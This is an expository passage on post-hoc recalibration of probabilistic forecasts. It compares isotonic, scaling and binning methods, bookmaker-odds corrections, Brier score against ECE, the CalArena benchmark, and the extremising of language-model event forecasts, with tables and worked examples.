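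Arad and Rosset's *normalization-aware isotonic regression* looks for such weights by minimizing the log loss after division. Merging neighbouring blocks no longer solves the problem, because every weight affects the others through the sum. They therefore start with the blocks from ordinary isotonic regression and improve them by random search. Each step moves one block's weight slightly up or down and rejects the move if it breaks the order. Otherwise, the search keeps the move if it improves the fit, and occasionally even if it worsens the fit, to avoid getting stuck.

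Their other method, *sorted cumulative isotonic regression*, avoids division almost entirely. It sorts the probabilities from highest to lowest and estimates how often the actual outcome is among the top one, the top two, and so on. For a forecast of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. An isotonic fit corrects each total, and the corrected value must rise with both the original total and the number of outcomes it includes. The differences between successive corrected totals are the new probabilities, which automatically add to 1. If the corrected totals were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.85, the new probabilities would be 0.3, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.15.

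Arad and Rosset compared seven recalibration methods and the option of not recalibrating, using 75 trained models across seven sets of images and texts. The table gives each method's average rank by Brier score, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst).

| Data set (classes, models) | Aware isotonic | Sorted cumulative | Pooled isotonic, divided | Separate isotonic, divided | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | None |
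|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (5, 22) | 3.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (10, 4) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Newsgroups (20, 10) | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Reuters news (52, 10) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100, 13) | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Food photographs (101, 8) | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
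| ImageNet (1,000, 8) | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |

Normalization-aware isotonic regression has an average rank of 2.7 when the data sets are weighted by their number of models. Pooled isotonic regression with division afterwards comes next at 3.5, and the rest range from 4.2 for vector scaling to 6.9 for no recalibration. The aware and pooled versions differ mainly in whether the fit takes the division into account, and the aware version ranks better on six of the seven data sets. Matrix scaling ranks first on the Yelp reviews, where it fits only 30 constants to 12,500 calibration cases, but does badly on nearly all the other data sets.

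Ranks don't show how large the differences are. For one overconfident network on CIFAR-100, the Brier score was 0.446 before recalibration, 0.371 after temperature scaling, 0.370 after pooled isotonic regression with division, and 0.359 with the aware version. Recalibrating at all made much more difference than the choice among these methods. The aware version took about 15 minutes on the largest data sets, where temperature scaling took seconds, and the sorted cumulative method took two hours on ImageNet.

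The test doesn't settle the dispute with Patel and colleagues, because it didn't include a one-versus-rest method that leaves the probabilities without making them sum to one. The aware version's advantage was much less consistent on class-wise calibration error, the measure that matters most to their argument. Separate isotonic maps beat it on three of the seven data sets, even after their outputs were divided by their sum.

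### Bookmakers' odds

Betting odds raise the same problem, because bookmakers deliberately set odds whose implied probabilities add to more than 1. Decimal odds of 5 pay 5 for every 1 staked, including the stake, so they would be fair for an event with probability 1/5. *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models* (Koning and Zijm, 2022) gives an example with odds of 5 and 1.16 on two outcomes. The inverses are 0.20 and 0.86, which add to 1.06. The excess of 0.06, called the *overround*, is the source of the bookmaker's profit.

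Most researchers divide the inverse odds by their sum, which is correct if bettors lose the same share of their stakes on every outcome. But in many markets they lose a larger share on outsiders, which economists call the *favourite-longshot bias*. Dividing by the sum then gives outsiders too much probability and favourites too little.

Shin's method, from 1993, assumes that a fraction z of bettors already know the result. They can hurt the bookmaker most on outsiders, where the payouts are largest, so the bookmaker shortens those odds the most. If b is the inverse odds of an outcome and B is the sum of the inverses, the probability is

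p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)b²/B) − z] / (2(1 − z)),

with z chosen so that the probabilities add to 1. With two outcomes, a little algebra shows that the difference p₁ − p₂ must equal b₁ − b₂. Shin's method then subtracts the same amount from both inverses, exactly as projection does. In Koning and Zijm's example it gives 0.17 and 0.83, against 0.19 and 0.81 from division.

The *power method* raises the inverse of each outcome's odds to the same power, chosen to make the sum 1. In *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026) propose subtracting the same number of standard errors from each inverse instead. They assume that the number of bets on an outcome is proportional to its inverse odds, b. This makes the standard error proportional to √(1 − b), so the method subtracts the most from outsiders. For a match with odds of 1.50, 4.20 and 7.00, the methods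 give these probabilities.

| Method | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse odds (sum 1.048) | 0.667 | 0.238 | 0.143 |
| Division | 0.636 | 0.227 | 0.136 |
| Shin | 0.647 | 0.223 | 0.129 |
| Projection | 0.651 | 0.222 | 0.127 |
| Power | 0.652 | 0.220 | 0.128 |
| Equal standard errors | 0.655 | 0.221 | 0.124 |

Goto and colleagues tested all of these except projection on 90,014 football matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons. They scored the methods by log loss rather than the Brier score.

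| Method | Bet365 | Bet&Win | Interwetten | Pinnacle | William Hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 1.00372 | 1.00417 | 1.00575 | 1.00449 | 1.00425 |
| Shin | 1.00336 | 1.00356 | 1.00477 | 1.00432 | 1.00360 |
| Power | 1.00334 | 1.00350 | 1.00455 | 1.00431 | 1.00349 |
| Equal standard errors | 1.00341 | 1.00349 | 1.00449 | 1.00428 | 1.00359 |

Division scores worst for every bookmaker, but by a small margin. Giving each result a probability of 1/3 would score ln 3, or 1.099. Switching from division to Shin's method increases the improvement over that score by at most about 1%, so even division captures nearly all of the information in the odds. Small differences can still matter for other uses of the probabilities. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that the choice of method can reverse conclusions about how uncertain match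 results are.

Vovk and Zhdanov (2007) divided by the sum in an earlier version of their paper on combining bookmakers. They noticed that the bookmaker with the worst Brier score also had a high average overround, about 0.13, and suggested that division gives less precise probabilities when the overround is larger. By 2009 they had switched to the power method.

Given past results, one can fit the correction instead of assuming it. Goto and colleagues raise the inverse odds to a fitted power and then divide by the sum, which is equivalent to temperature scaling. The best power was above 1 for all five bookmakers, from 1.06 for Pinnacle to 1.15 for Interwetten, so dividing by the sum alone gave probabilities that were not extreme enough. For every bookmaker, this one-parameter method had a lower log loss than multinomial logistic regression, which fits many more parameters.

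Using one power for all three results is still too simple. The fitted version predicted significantly too few draws for four of the five bookmakers, whereas plain division got the number of draws about right for all five. Draws are usually outsiders in the odds, but they seem to show less favourite-longshot bias than wins. Goto and colleagues suggest fitting a separate power for draws, which would be closer to vector scaling. The right correction may also differ between leagues. Koning and Zijm found that Shin's probabilities were unbiased in the English Premier League, but that favourites in Spain's La Liga won more often than either Shin's method or division implied.

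## Comparing recalibration methods by quadratic loss

The ranking of recalibration methods can depend on the measure used. In the largest part of the *CalArena* benchmark, histogram binning with equal-count bins ranks first of 20 entries by ECE and last by Brier score. The rankings differ because the Brier score also penalizes the information that a recalibration map loses.

### Post-hoc improvement

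Berta and colleagues, who built *CalArena*, judge a map by its *post-hoc improvement*. This is the forecaster's loss before recalibration minus the loss after it, on data that played no part in fitting the map. Their main version uses the Brier score, so that

improvement = fall in the calibration term − rise in the refinement term.

No map can lower the refinement term, so a positive improvement can only come from better calibration. A map that merges forecasts is penalized for the detail it removes. The measure doesn't require estimating the two terms separately, so it needs no bins.

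The record of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 shows the difference from ECE, if we take its observed frequencies as the true probabilities.

| Corrected forecasts | ECE | Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 (no change) | 0.14 | 0.244 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.022 |
| 0.614, 0.614, 0.3 | 0 | 0.229 | 0.015 |
| 0.52 every time | 0 | 0.250 | −0.006 |

All three maps reduce the ECE to zero, but the last one makes the forecasts worse. Lane describes a similar before-and-after measure, the *calibration gain*, which works with any measure of calibration error. With ECE, all three maps would have the same gain of 0.14.

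Post-hoc improvement is useful only for comparing maps applied to the same forecasts, and it doesn't measure how much miscalibration is left. Comparing the calibration of different models is harder because they also differ in accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that controlling for accuracy can change which language models rank as better calibrated.

### What is wrong with the expected calibration error

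Wide bins lower the ECE by letting opposite errors cancel, while narrow bins raise it. A narrow bin holds few outcomes, so its observed frequency can differ from the forecast by chance alone. These differences can't cancel across bins because the ECE averages their absolute values. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore has an expected measured ECE above zero.

In a bin with n_b outcomes and true frequency f, the observed frequency has a standard error of √(f(1 − f)/n_b), and its average absolute error is about 0.8 times that. For N calibrated forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1 and sorted into B bins, this bias makes the expected ECE about 0.31 × √(B/N).

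| Forecasts | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

With 100 forecasts and ten bins, perfectly calibrated forecasts appear to have an average error of 10 percentage points. The bias also favours crude maps, because a map with few distinct outputs fills few bins. After 1,000 outcomes, a correct constant forecast of 0.5 has an expected ECE of 0.013, compared with 0.031 for the evenly spread forecasts.

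Lane describes *consistency resampling*, a way to allow for the bias. It redraws the forecasts with replacement and then draws new outcomes using an assumed calibration map. If the assumed map leaves every forecast unchanged, the simulated ECEs are those that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by chance. The Brier score needs no such correction because it averages one loss per forecast, so its expected value is the same for 100 forecasts as for 10,000.

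Rewarding a constant forecast is the more serious defect, and it occurs in real comparisons. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* ranked 21 classifiers before any recalibration, including one that always forecasts the overall frequency in the training data. That classifier had the best average rank on ECI, an ECE-type measure.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) reports a subtler case. Language models rated texts on scales such as politeness and estimated the chance that each rating was close enough to a human one. These are the results for the stated confidence of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, averaged over nine data sets.

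| Map | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.389 | 0.376 |
| Platt scaling | 0.026 | 0.157 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.283 | 0.250 |

Wang and colleagues noticed that Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression had moved nearly all the forecasts into a narrow range around the base rate, despite a low ECE of 0.026. They call this "resolution collapse" and prefer temperature scaling, which they say preserves the model's ability to tell good ratings from bad ones.

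The reported Brier scores, however, suggest that Platt scaling destroyed little information, because the stated confidence contained little to begin with. Temperature scaling's score of 0.250 is what a constant forecast of 50% gets. The method has no intercept, so it can't move a forecast from one side of 0.5 to the other, and if a model is confident but usually wrong, the best temperature flattens every forecast towards 0.5. If that happened here, an ECE of 0.283 means that only about 22% of the ratings were close enough. A constant forecast of 0.22 would score 0.17, not far from Platt scaling's 0.157, though this calculation is rough because the figures are averages. Platt scaling made the forecasts better calibrated but left them nearly useless, and the ECE alone can't distinguish that from success.

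ECE and the Brier score can agree. In the experiments of *Clustered Calibration* (2025), their average rank correlation was 0.94. They diverge when the methods being compared keep different amounts of detail, as bins and smooth curves do.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a map replaces a forecast p with q, and q is the true probability. The gain on one question with outcome y is

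(p − y)² − (q − y)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2y).

On average this is (p − q)². Its standard deviation is 2|p − q|√(q(1 − q)), which is close to |p − q| when q is near 0.5. Write d for the size of the move. Over n independent questions, the average gain is then about d², with a standard error of d/√n. The gain reaches two standard errors, the usual minimum for ruling out chance, when

n = 4/d².

If events forecast at 0.6 happen half the time, moving the forecast to 0.5 lowers the quadratic loss by 0.11 when the event doesn't happen and raises it by 0.09 when it does. The average improvement is 0.01, and detecting it takes 400 questions. Correcting an error half as large, 0.05, improves the average loss by 0.0025 and takes four times as many questions, 1,600, to detect.

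Even these numbers are optimistic, because when the expected gain is exactly two standard errors, the measured gain will fall short of that by chance in about half of all tests. An 80% chance of success with a move of 0.1 takes about 800 questions, and more if the questions are related, since related questions add less evidence than independent ones. Moves near 0 or 1 are easier to confirm because the outcomes there vary less. Correctly moving 0.8 to 0.9 takes 144 questions rather than 400.

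The calculation assumes that we score the original and corrected forecasts on the same questions. On the existing record, the map to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 lowers the average quadratic loss by 0.022, and we would need about 160 new questions to detect that improvement. If we scored the original forecasts on one set of questions and the corrected ones on another, we would need about 860 questions in each set, because chance differences between the questions would no longer cancel.

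When predicted probabilities are near 0.5, detecting an improvement of g in the Brier score takes about 4/g questions. Detecting an improvement of 0.003 therefore takes about 1,300 questions, and telling apart two good maps whose scores differ by 0.0005 can take 8,000. Few single data sets are that large, so a serious comparison has to combine many of them.

### The CalArena benchmark

*CalArena* (2026) combines 1,791 experiments, each of which pairs a model with a data set.

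| Models and data | Outcomes | Data sets | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical models, tables | 2 | 104 | 832 |
| Newer models, tables | 2 | 30 | 314 |
| Image classifiers | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Classical models, tables | 3 or more | 65 | 520 |
| Newer models, tables | 3 or more | 8 | 84 |
| Image classifiers | 3 or more | 6 | 20 |
| Image classifiers, ImageNet | 1,000 | 1 | 8 |

The classical group includes logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and two ordinary neural networks. Most of the newer models are large networks pretrained for tabular data.

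Berta and colleagues rank the methods by *win rate*, the share of competitors a method beats in each experiment, averaged over a group of experiments. The unrecalibrated model counts as a competitor. For yes-or-no events on classical tables, it scores about 0.5, and the best methods reach only about 0.6. On the newer models, three methods exceed 0.7, while the unrecalibrated model falls below 0.5. The gap is much wider on images, where Platt scaling exceeds 0.8 and the unrecalibrated model falls below 0.2.

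Win rates ignore the size of a victory, so the average gains are a useful check. A positive ECE figure here means a reduction.

| Method | Classical: Brier gain | Classical: ECE gain | Newer: Brier gain | Newer: ECE gain | Images: Brier gain | Images: ECE gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| Splines | 0.0035 | 0.010 | 0.0022 | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
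| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Platt, on log-odds | 0.0030 | 0.008 | 0.0025 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| Centred isotonic | 0.0030 | 0.011 | 0.0021 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.0028 | 0.014 | 0.0016 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Isotonic | 0.0023 | 0.018 | 0.0015 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Platt, on probabilities | 0.0016 | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.036 |
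| Bayesian binning (BBQ) | 0.0010 | 0.024 | 0.0002 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Equal-width bins | 0.0008 | 0.021 | −0.0002 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.034 |
| Scaling-binning | −0.0032 | 0.023 | −0.0025 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| Equal-count bins | −0.0044 | 0.024 | −0.0030 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

*Quadratic scaling* is Platt scaling with an added term, a constant times the square of the log-odds. Quadratic scaling, beta calibration and Platt scaling on the log-odds have the three best win rates, averaged over the three groups. All three methods fit smooth curves with two or three constants.

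The four binning methods at the bottom of the table have the four best ECE scores on both kinds of tabular data, but two of them make the Brier score worse. Berta and colleagues measure ECE with 15 bins and treat it only as a diagnostic, because such measures favour maps that output a few fixed values.

Binning does help on images, where equal-count bins lower the Brier score by 0.026. These classifiers are so badly calibrated that the correction outweighs the noise and loss of detail that binning introduces. Berta and colleagues cite the gap between isotonic regression and its centred version as evidence that smoothness helps. The average gains support this on tabular data but not on images, where ordinary isotonic regression does slightly better. Platt scaling does consistently worse on raw probabilities than on log-odds, as expected, because on raw probabilities it can't leave calibrated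 forecasts unchanged.

The gains on tabular data are small and uncertain. For classical models, the best average gain is 0.0036 with a 95% margin of error of 0.0039, so it could be zero. On images, Platt scaling gains 0.034 with a margin of 0.015. It therefore makes sense to check whether a tabular model needs recalibration at all. For an image classifier, almost any sensible smooth map is better than none.

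With several outcomes, the main question is whether to correct all the probabilities together or one at a time. The table gives average gains in Brier score. A dash marks methods that were too slow to run.

| Method | Classical tables | Newer tables | Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Together* | | | | |
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.0063 | 0.0002 | 0.052 | – |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.0052 | 0.0002 | 0.048 | 0.003 |
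| Temperature scaling | 0.0041 | −0.0002 | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | −0.0004 | −0.0006 | −0.101 | – |
| *One at a time* | | | | |
| Splines | 0.0052 | 0.0003 | 0.044 | – |
| Platt scaling | 0.0050 | 0.0000 | 0.045 | 0.001 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0045 | −0.0006 | 0.042 | −0.015 |
| Equal-count bins | −0.0439 | −0.0181 | −0.051 | −0.651 |

With few outcomes, structured matrix scaling and one-versus-rest splines are about equally good, though matrix scaling loses more often than it wins on data sets with three outcomes. Its win rate rises quickly as Berta and colleagues add data sets with four, five and six outcomes. On image data sets, one of which has 100 classes, its win rate is nearly 0.95. On ImageNet, where structured matrix scaling would have to fit about a million constants, the best method is an extension of temperature scaling that mixes the rescaled forecast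 with the original one and with equal probabilities for every class.

Equal-count binning fails on ImageNet because it gives many classes the same probability. Each class makes up about 0.1% of the images, and nearly all of its members fall in the top tenth of forecasts for that class, so the map gives that whole tenth a probability of about 1%. For any one image, around 100 classes then tie at 1%, and the classifier can no longer pick the right one. Accuracy falls by 74 percentage points, yet the ECE, which Berta and colleagues compute here from the top prediction alone, improves by 0.028.

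General-purpose learning programs did not make good maps by default, although one of them, CatBoost, had the largest average gain on classical tables with several outcomes. On yes-or-no events, CatBoost did better when Berta and colleagues limited it to small trees and required the corrected probability to rise with the original.

Berta, Holzmüller, Bach and Jordan also invented quadratic scaling and structured matrix scaling, the overall winner when there are several outcomes. This calls for some caution, since people tend to know best how to set up their own methods. They published the predictions and the code, so others can rerun the comparison. They used fixed settings for every method, which may hurt those that need tuning. They also left out several recent methods for which they found no public code, including Arad and Rosset's normalization-aware isotonic regression.

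### Two smaller studies

An average over many experiments can hide the conditions under which a method fails. In *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, Virdee (2026) compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression on four altered versions of a single data set. The table gives the change in Brier score, where negative numbers are improvements, and the calibration slope after recalibration, which should be 1.

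| Condition | Temperature: Brier change | Isotonic: Brier change | Temperature: slope | Isotonic: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −0.0002 | +0.0267 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| C2 | −0.0030 | +0.0558 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| C3 | −0.0052 | −0.0037 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| C4 | −0.0074 | +0.0405 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

Temperature scaling slightly improved the Brier score in all four conditions. Isotonic regression improved it in one condition and worsened it considerably in the other three. Virdee first pooled the conditions and missed this change of sign. Pooling would not have made isotonic regression look good, though, because on a simple average it worsened the score by 0.03. The very low slopes mean that its forecasts were far too extreme, possibly because it produced outputs at or near 0 and 1. The evidence is thin because the study uses one unnamed data set and gives no margins of error for the Brier changes,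 but it agrees with the theory that a map with only one constant has fewer ways to go wrong.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* tested five recalibration methods on yes-or-no tasks from the same collection that supplied *CalArena*'s newer tabular models. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% on average but slightly raised the log loss. Platt scaling lowered the log loss by 9.8% on average but improved only half of the cases, so a few large gains must account for the average. Venn-Abers prediction reduced both scores the most, lowering the Brier score by 4.1% and the log loss by 14.2% on average, and beta calibration did nearly as well.

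In *CalArena*, by contrast, Venn-Abers prediction barely beats the unrecalibrated model on tabular data by win rate. One likely reason for the difference is that the smaller study, *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, includes weak classifiers such as naive Bayes and averages percentage changes, so large improvements to a few very poor forecasts can raise the average considerably. *CalArena* also keeps each model fixed and changes only the recalibration map, whereas *Classifier Calibration at Scale* takes the calibration set out of the training data, so the recalibrated model has also learned from fewer cases. Someone with limited data faces the same trade-off, and the strongest models, such as CatBoost, seldom gained from it.

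### Quadratic against logarithmic loss

Berta and colleagues chose the Brier score because log loss can be infinite. The drawback is that some serious errors barely increase the Brier score. The table gives the expected loss that a wrong forecast adds.

| True probability | Stated | Added Brier score | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.037 |
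| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | infinite |

Suppose one forecast puts a 1% risk at 0.1%, and another gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads. The first error raises the expected Brier score by less than a hundredth as much as the second, but it raises the expected log loss by about two thirds as much. For small errors, the expected log loss rises by roughly the squared error divided by 2q(1 − q), where q is the true probability, so an error of the same size raises it more when q is near 0 or 1.

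Which treatment is right depends on how people use the forecasts. Suppose someone takes a precaution whenever the forecast is above a threshold c. This is the correct threshold if a needless precaution causes a loss of c and a missed event causes a loss of 1 − c. If many people use the same forecast p and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average loss is (1 − p)²/2 when the event happens and p²/2 when it doesn't, which is half the Brier score. The log loss instead weights each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% gets 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%.

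The Brier score is therefore a sensible default when nobody knows who will use the forecasts. For rare disasters, where people act on a 1% risk, log loss is more relevant. In *CalArena*'s largest group, isotonic regression improves the Brier score by 0.0023 but raises the log loss by 0.16. Venn-Abers prediction improves the Brier score slightly more there and lowers the log loss by 0.016, so it is a much safer choice for forecasting rare disasters. The leading smooth curves improve both scores, so the choice between the two losses matters less for them.

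### Does a good quadratic score carry over to other rules?

In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart ask how far results for the quadratic rule extend to other bounded proper scoring rules. Every decision problem with bounded payoffs produces such a rule. For example, the decision whether to take the precaution produces one for any given threshold.

Good calibration under quadratic loss carries over to any other bounded proper rule, because that rule's calibration term is at most a constant times the square root of the quadratic calibration term. Cutting the quadratic term by a factor of 100 therefore cuts this upper bound by a factor of at least 10. If the rule's loss changes gradually with the forecast, the bound is proportional to the quadratic term itself, so it also falls by a factor of 100.

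Calibeating, which compares one forecaster's score with another's refinement term, need not carry over. Foster and Hart prove this with an example of ten events, five of which happen. The first forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 to five events, of which one happens, and 0.8 to the other five, of which four happen. The second gives 1 to two events that happen, 0 to two that don't, and 0.5 to the remaining six, of which three happen. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

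| Measure (lower is better) | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Spherical loss | 0.1754 | 0.1757 |
| Lost bets at even odds | 2 in 10 | 3 in 10 |

The *spherical* loss is 1 minus the ratio of the probability given to the actual outcome to √(p² + (1 − p)²). The second forecaster calibeats the first by the Brier score but not by the spherical loss. The shortfall is tiny under the spherical loss but large for someone who bets at even odds. On the six occasions when the second forecaster said 0.5, the first had said 0.2 the three times the event didn't happen and 0.8 the three times it did. The second forecaster discarded that information and made up for it on other occasions.

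A fixed recalibration map can't produce this reversal because it adds no information to make up for what it discards, but online methods can because their outputs also depend on past outcomes. Foster and Hart prove that the running bin average is safe for every rule whose loss changes gradually, with an excess loss that shrinks about as fast as it does for the Brier score. It fails for some rules whose loss jumps suddenly, such as the even-odds bets in the example of alternating rainy and dry days.

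*Complete calibeating* removes the exception by requiring the new forecast to match the observed frequency within every combination of old and new forecast. The new forecaster therefore can't discard any useful information in the old forecasts. The second forecaster fails this requirement because none of the events given 0.2 by the first and 0.5 by the second happened. A method can meet it by running a separate randomized calibrator in each of the original forecaster's bins, and its guarantee then holds for every bounded proper scoring rule at once.

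## Recalibrating language models' forecasts of real events

The benchmarks described so far scored classifiers on thousands of similar cases. Forecasts of elections, prices and wars are harder to recalibrate because outcomes arrive slowly and the questions differ more from one another. Large language models (programs trained to predict text) can now search the news and give probabilities for such events. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether correcting those probabilities afterwards improves them, and their results conflict.

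### Extremising and the factor √3

*Extremising* moves every forecast away from 0.5, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a constant above 1. This multiplication is Platt scaling with no intercept and a slope chosen in advance, so it needs no calibration set. A popular constant is √3, or about 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. It changes a forecast of 0.70 to 0.81 by raising the log-odds from 0.85 to 1.47.

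This move lowers the expected Brier score by about 0.010 if events forecast at 0.70 happen 80% of the time, and raises it by about 0.013 if they happen 70% of the time. The break-even frequency is halfway between the old forecast and the new one, because its squared distance to each is the same.

| Forecast | After multiplying by √3 | Helps if the event happens more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 63% |
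| 0.70 | 0.81 | 76% |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 86% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 94% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 97% |

Forecasts below 0.5 move towards 0 in the same way. The factor worsens the Brier score from 0.244 to 0.276 for the forecaster who said 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, whose best slope was 0.473.

One reason to extremise is that averaging forecasts can leave the result too close to 50%. Suppose an event starts at even odds and two forecasters each hold a separate piece of evidence that raises its probability to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of about 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, so its log-odds should be multiplied by 2. If both forecasters got their evidence from the same article, however, 70% was already correct and the factor should be 1.

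The argument also depends on the starting probability. If it is 20% and each of two pieces of evidence alone would raise it to 30%, the two together justify 42%. Multiplying the log-odds of 30% by √3 lowers the forecast to 19% when it should rise. Extremising treats 50% as the neutral forecast, but many real questions have a base rate far from 50%.

### The AIA Forecaster

The second reason is specific to language models. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, argue that these models hedge towards 0.5, giving perhaps 0.6 to an event with a true probability of 0.85. They suspect this comes from the later stage of training, in which people rate the models' answers. In their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs, ten copies of a model search the news and forecast independently. A supervisor model then runs further searches to settle their disagreements,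 and Platt scaling with a slope of √3 produces the final probability.

They compared corrections on 498 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws on prediction markets and on data series such as share prices. They fitted some maps on a set of questions that Halawi and colleagues released in 2024, and others on ForecastBench itself. For the ForecastBench maps, they corrected the forecast for each question with a map fitted to the other questions.

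| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremised average log-odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The uncorrected average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140, and the fixed factor lowered it to 0.1076, an improvement of 0.0064. This may overstate the factor's effect, because Alur and colleagues also give 0.1076 as the score of the complete system, and the supervisor alone lowers the score to 0.1125. If the corrected score includes the supervisor's effect, the factor accounts for 0.0049 of the improvement.

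The median forecast of a panel of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.1110 on the same questions. Either gain is enough to move the system from slightly worse than that to slightly better, though the final difference is within the range of chance. Alur and colleagues also applied the correction to the superforecasters, and the system stayed ahead even with the slope that suited them best, 1.72. The system's own best slope was 2.27, so √3 corrected it too little.

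The results separate two causes of failure, too little data and a change of benchmark. On the same benchmark, isotonic regression scored 0.0026 worse than Platt scaling. The earlier variance estimates for evenly spread forecasts predict a gap of about 0.0024 with 498 outcomes, so the shortage of data can explain nearly all of the difference. Platt scaling scored 0.0033 worse when moved to another benchmark, about five times the 0.0006 that the same estimates attribute to noise in its two constants. The questions or the forecasts must have differed in a way that called for a different map. Isotonic regression had both problems and kept a gain of only 0.0006.

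### The same factor on a different forecaster

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a paper from the same laboratory and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same factor to a simpler forecaster and got the opposite result. They tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, with web search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench releases between May and July 2026. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no support for extremising.

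The two experiments differ in the model, the questions and the number of runs, so we can't tell which difference mattered, but the number of runs is a plausible explanation. Yuan and colleagues corrected single forecasts, while the AIA system averaged ten. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 lowered its score to 0.1417, which implies that a single run typically differs from the model's average by about 10 percentage points. Near 0.5, extremising multiplies that noise by 1.73. An average contains much less noise and is more likely to be too close to 0.5.

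GPT-5.1's probabilities may also have been slightly too high overall, since multiplying them all by one number slightly below 1 improved the score by 1.2%. A factor applied symmetrically around 0.5 cannot correct this bias.

### Contradictions between related questions

Yuan and colleagues mainly studied whether a model's forecasts agree with one another. They asked GPT-5.1 each question and its negation, and the two probabilities often did not add to 1. Extremising the forecasts increased the average squared discrepancy by 61%, from 0.047 to 0.076.

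Most of this follows from arithmetic. If the model says 0.7 for an event and 0.3 for its negation, the extremised values are 0.81 and 0.19, which still add to 1. If it says 0.7 and 0.4, they become 0.81 and 0.33, so the excess over 1 grows from 0.10 to 0.14 and its square doubles. The factor therefore doesn't create contradictions between a question and its negation, but it enlarges existing ones unless the forecasts are close to 0 or 1.

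With three or more exclusive outcomes, the extremising factor can make consistent probabilities inconsistent. For example, it changes 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.33, 0.19 and 0.19, which add up to only 0.71. Yet the discrepancy on such questions fell by 5% in the experiment. Most probabilities in a long list are below 0.5, so extremising lowers them, which helps when their sum is too high, as GPT-5.1's sums probably were on the whole.

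Projection removes every contradiction from a set of forecasts by moving them to the nearest consistent set. Suppose the model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first, and projection changes both to 45%. Yuan and colleagues object that this may make a correct forecast wrong. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, projection moves the first forecast from the correct 40% to 45%.

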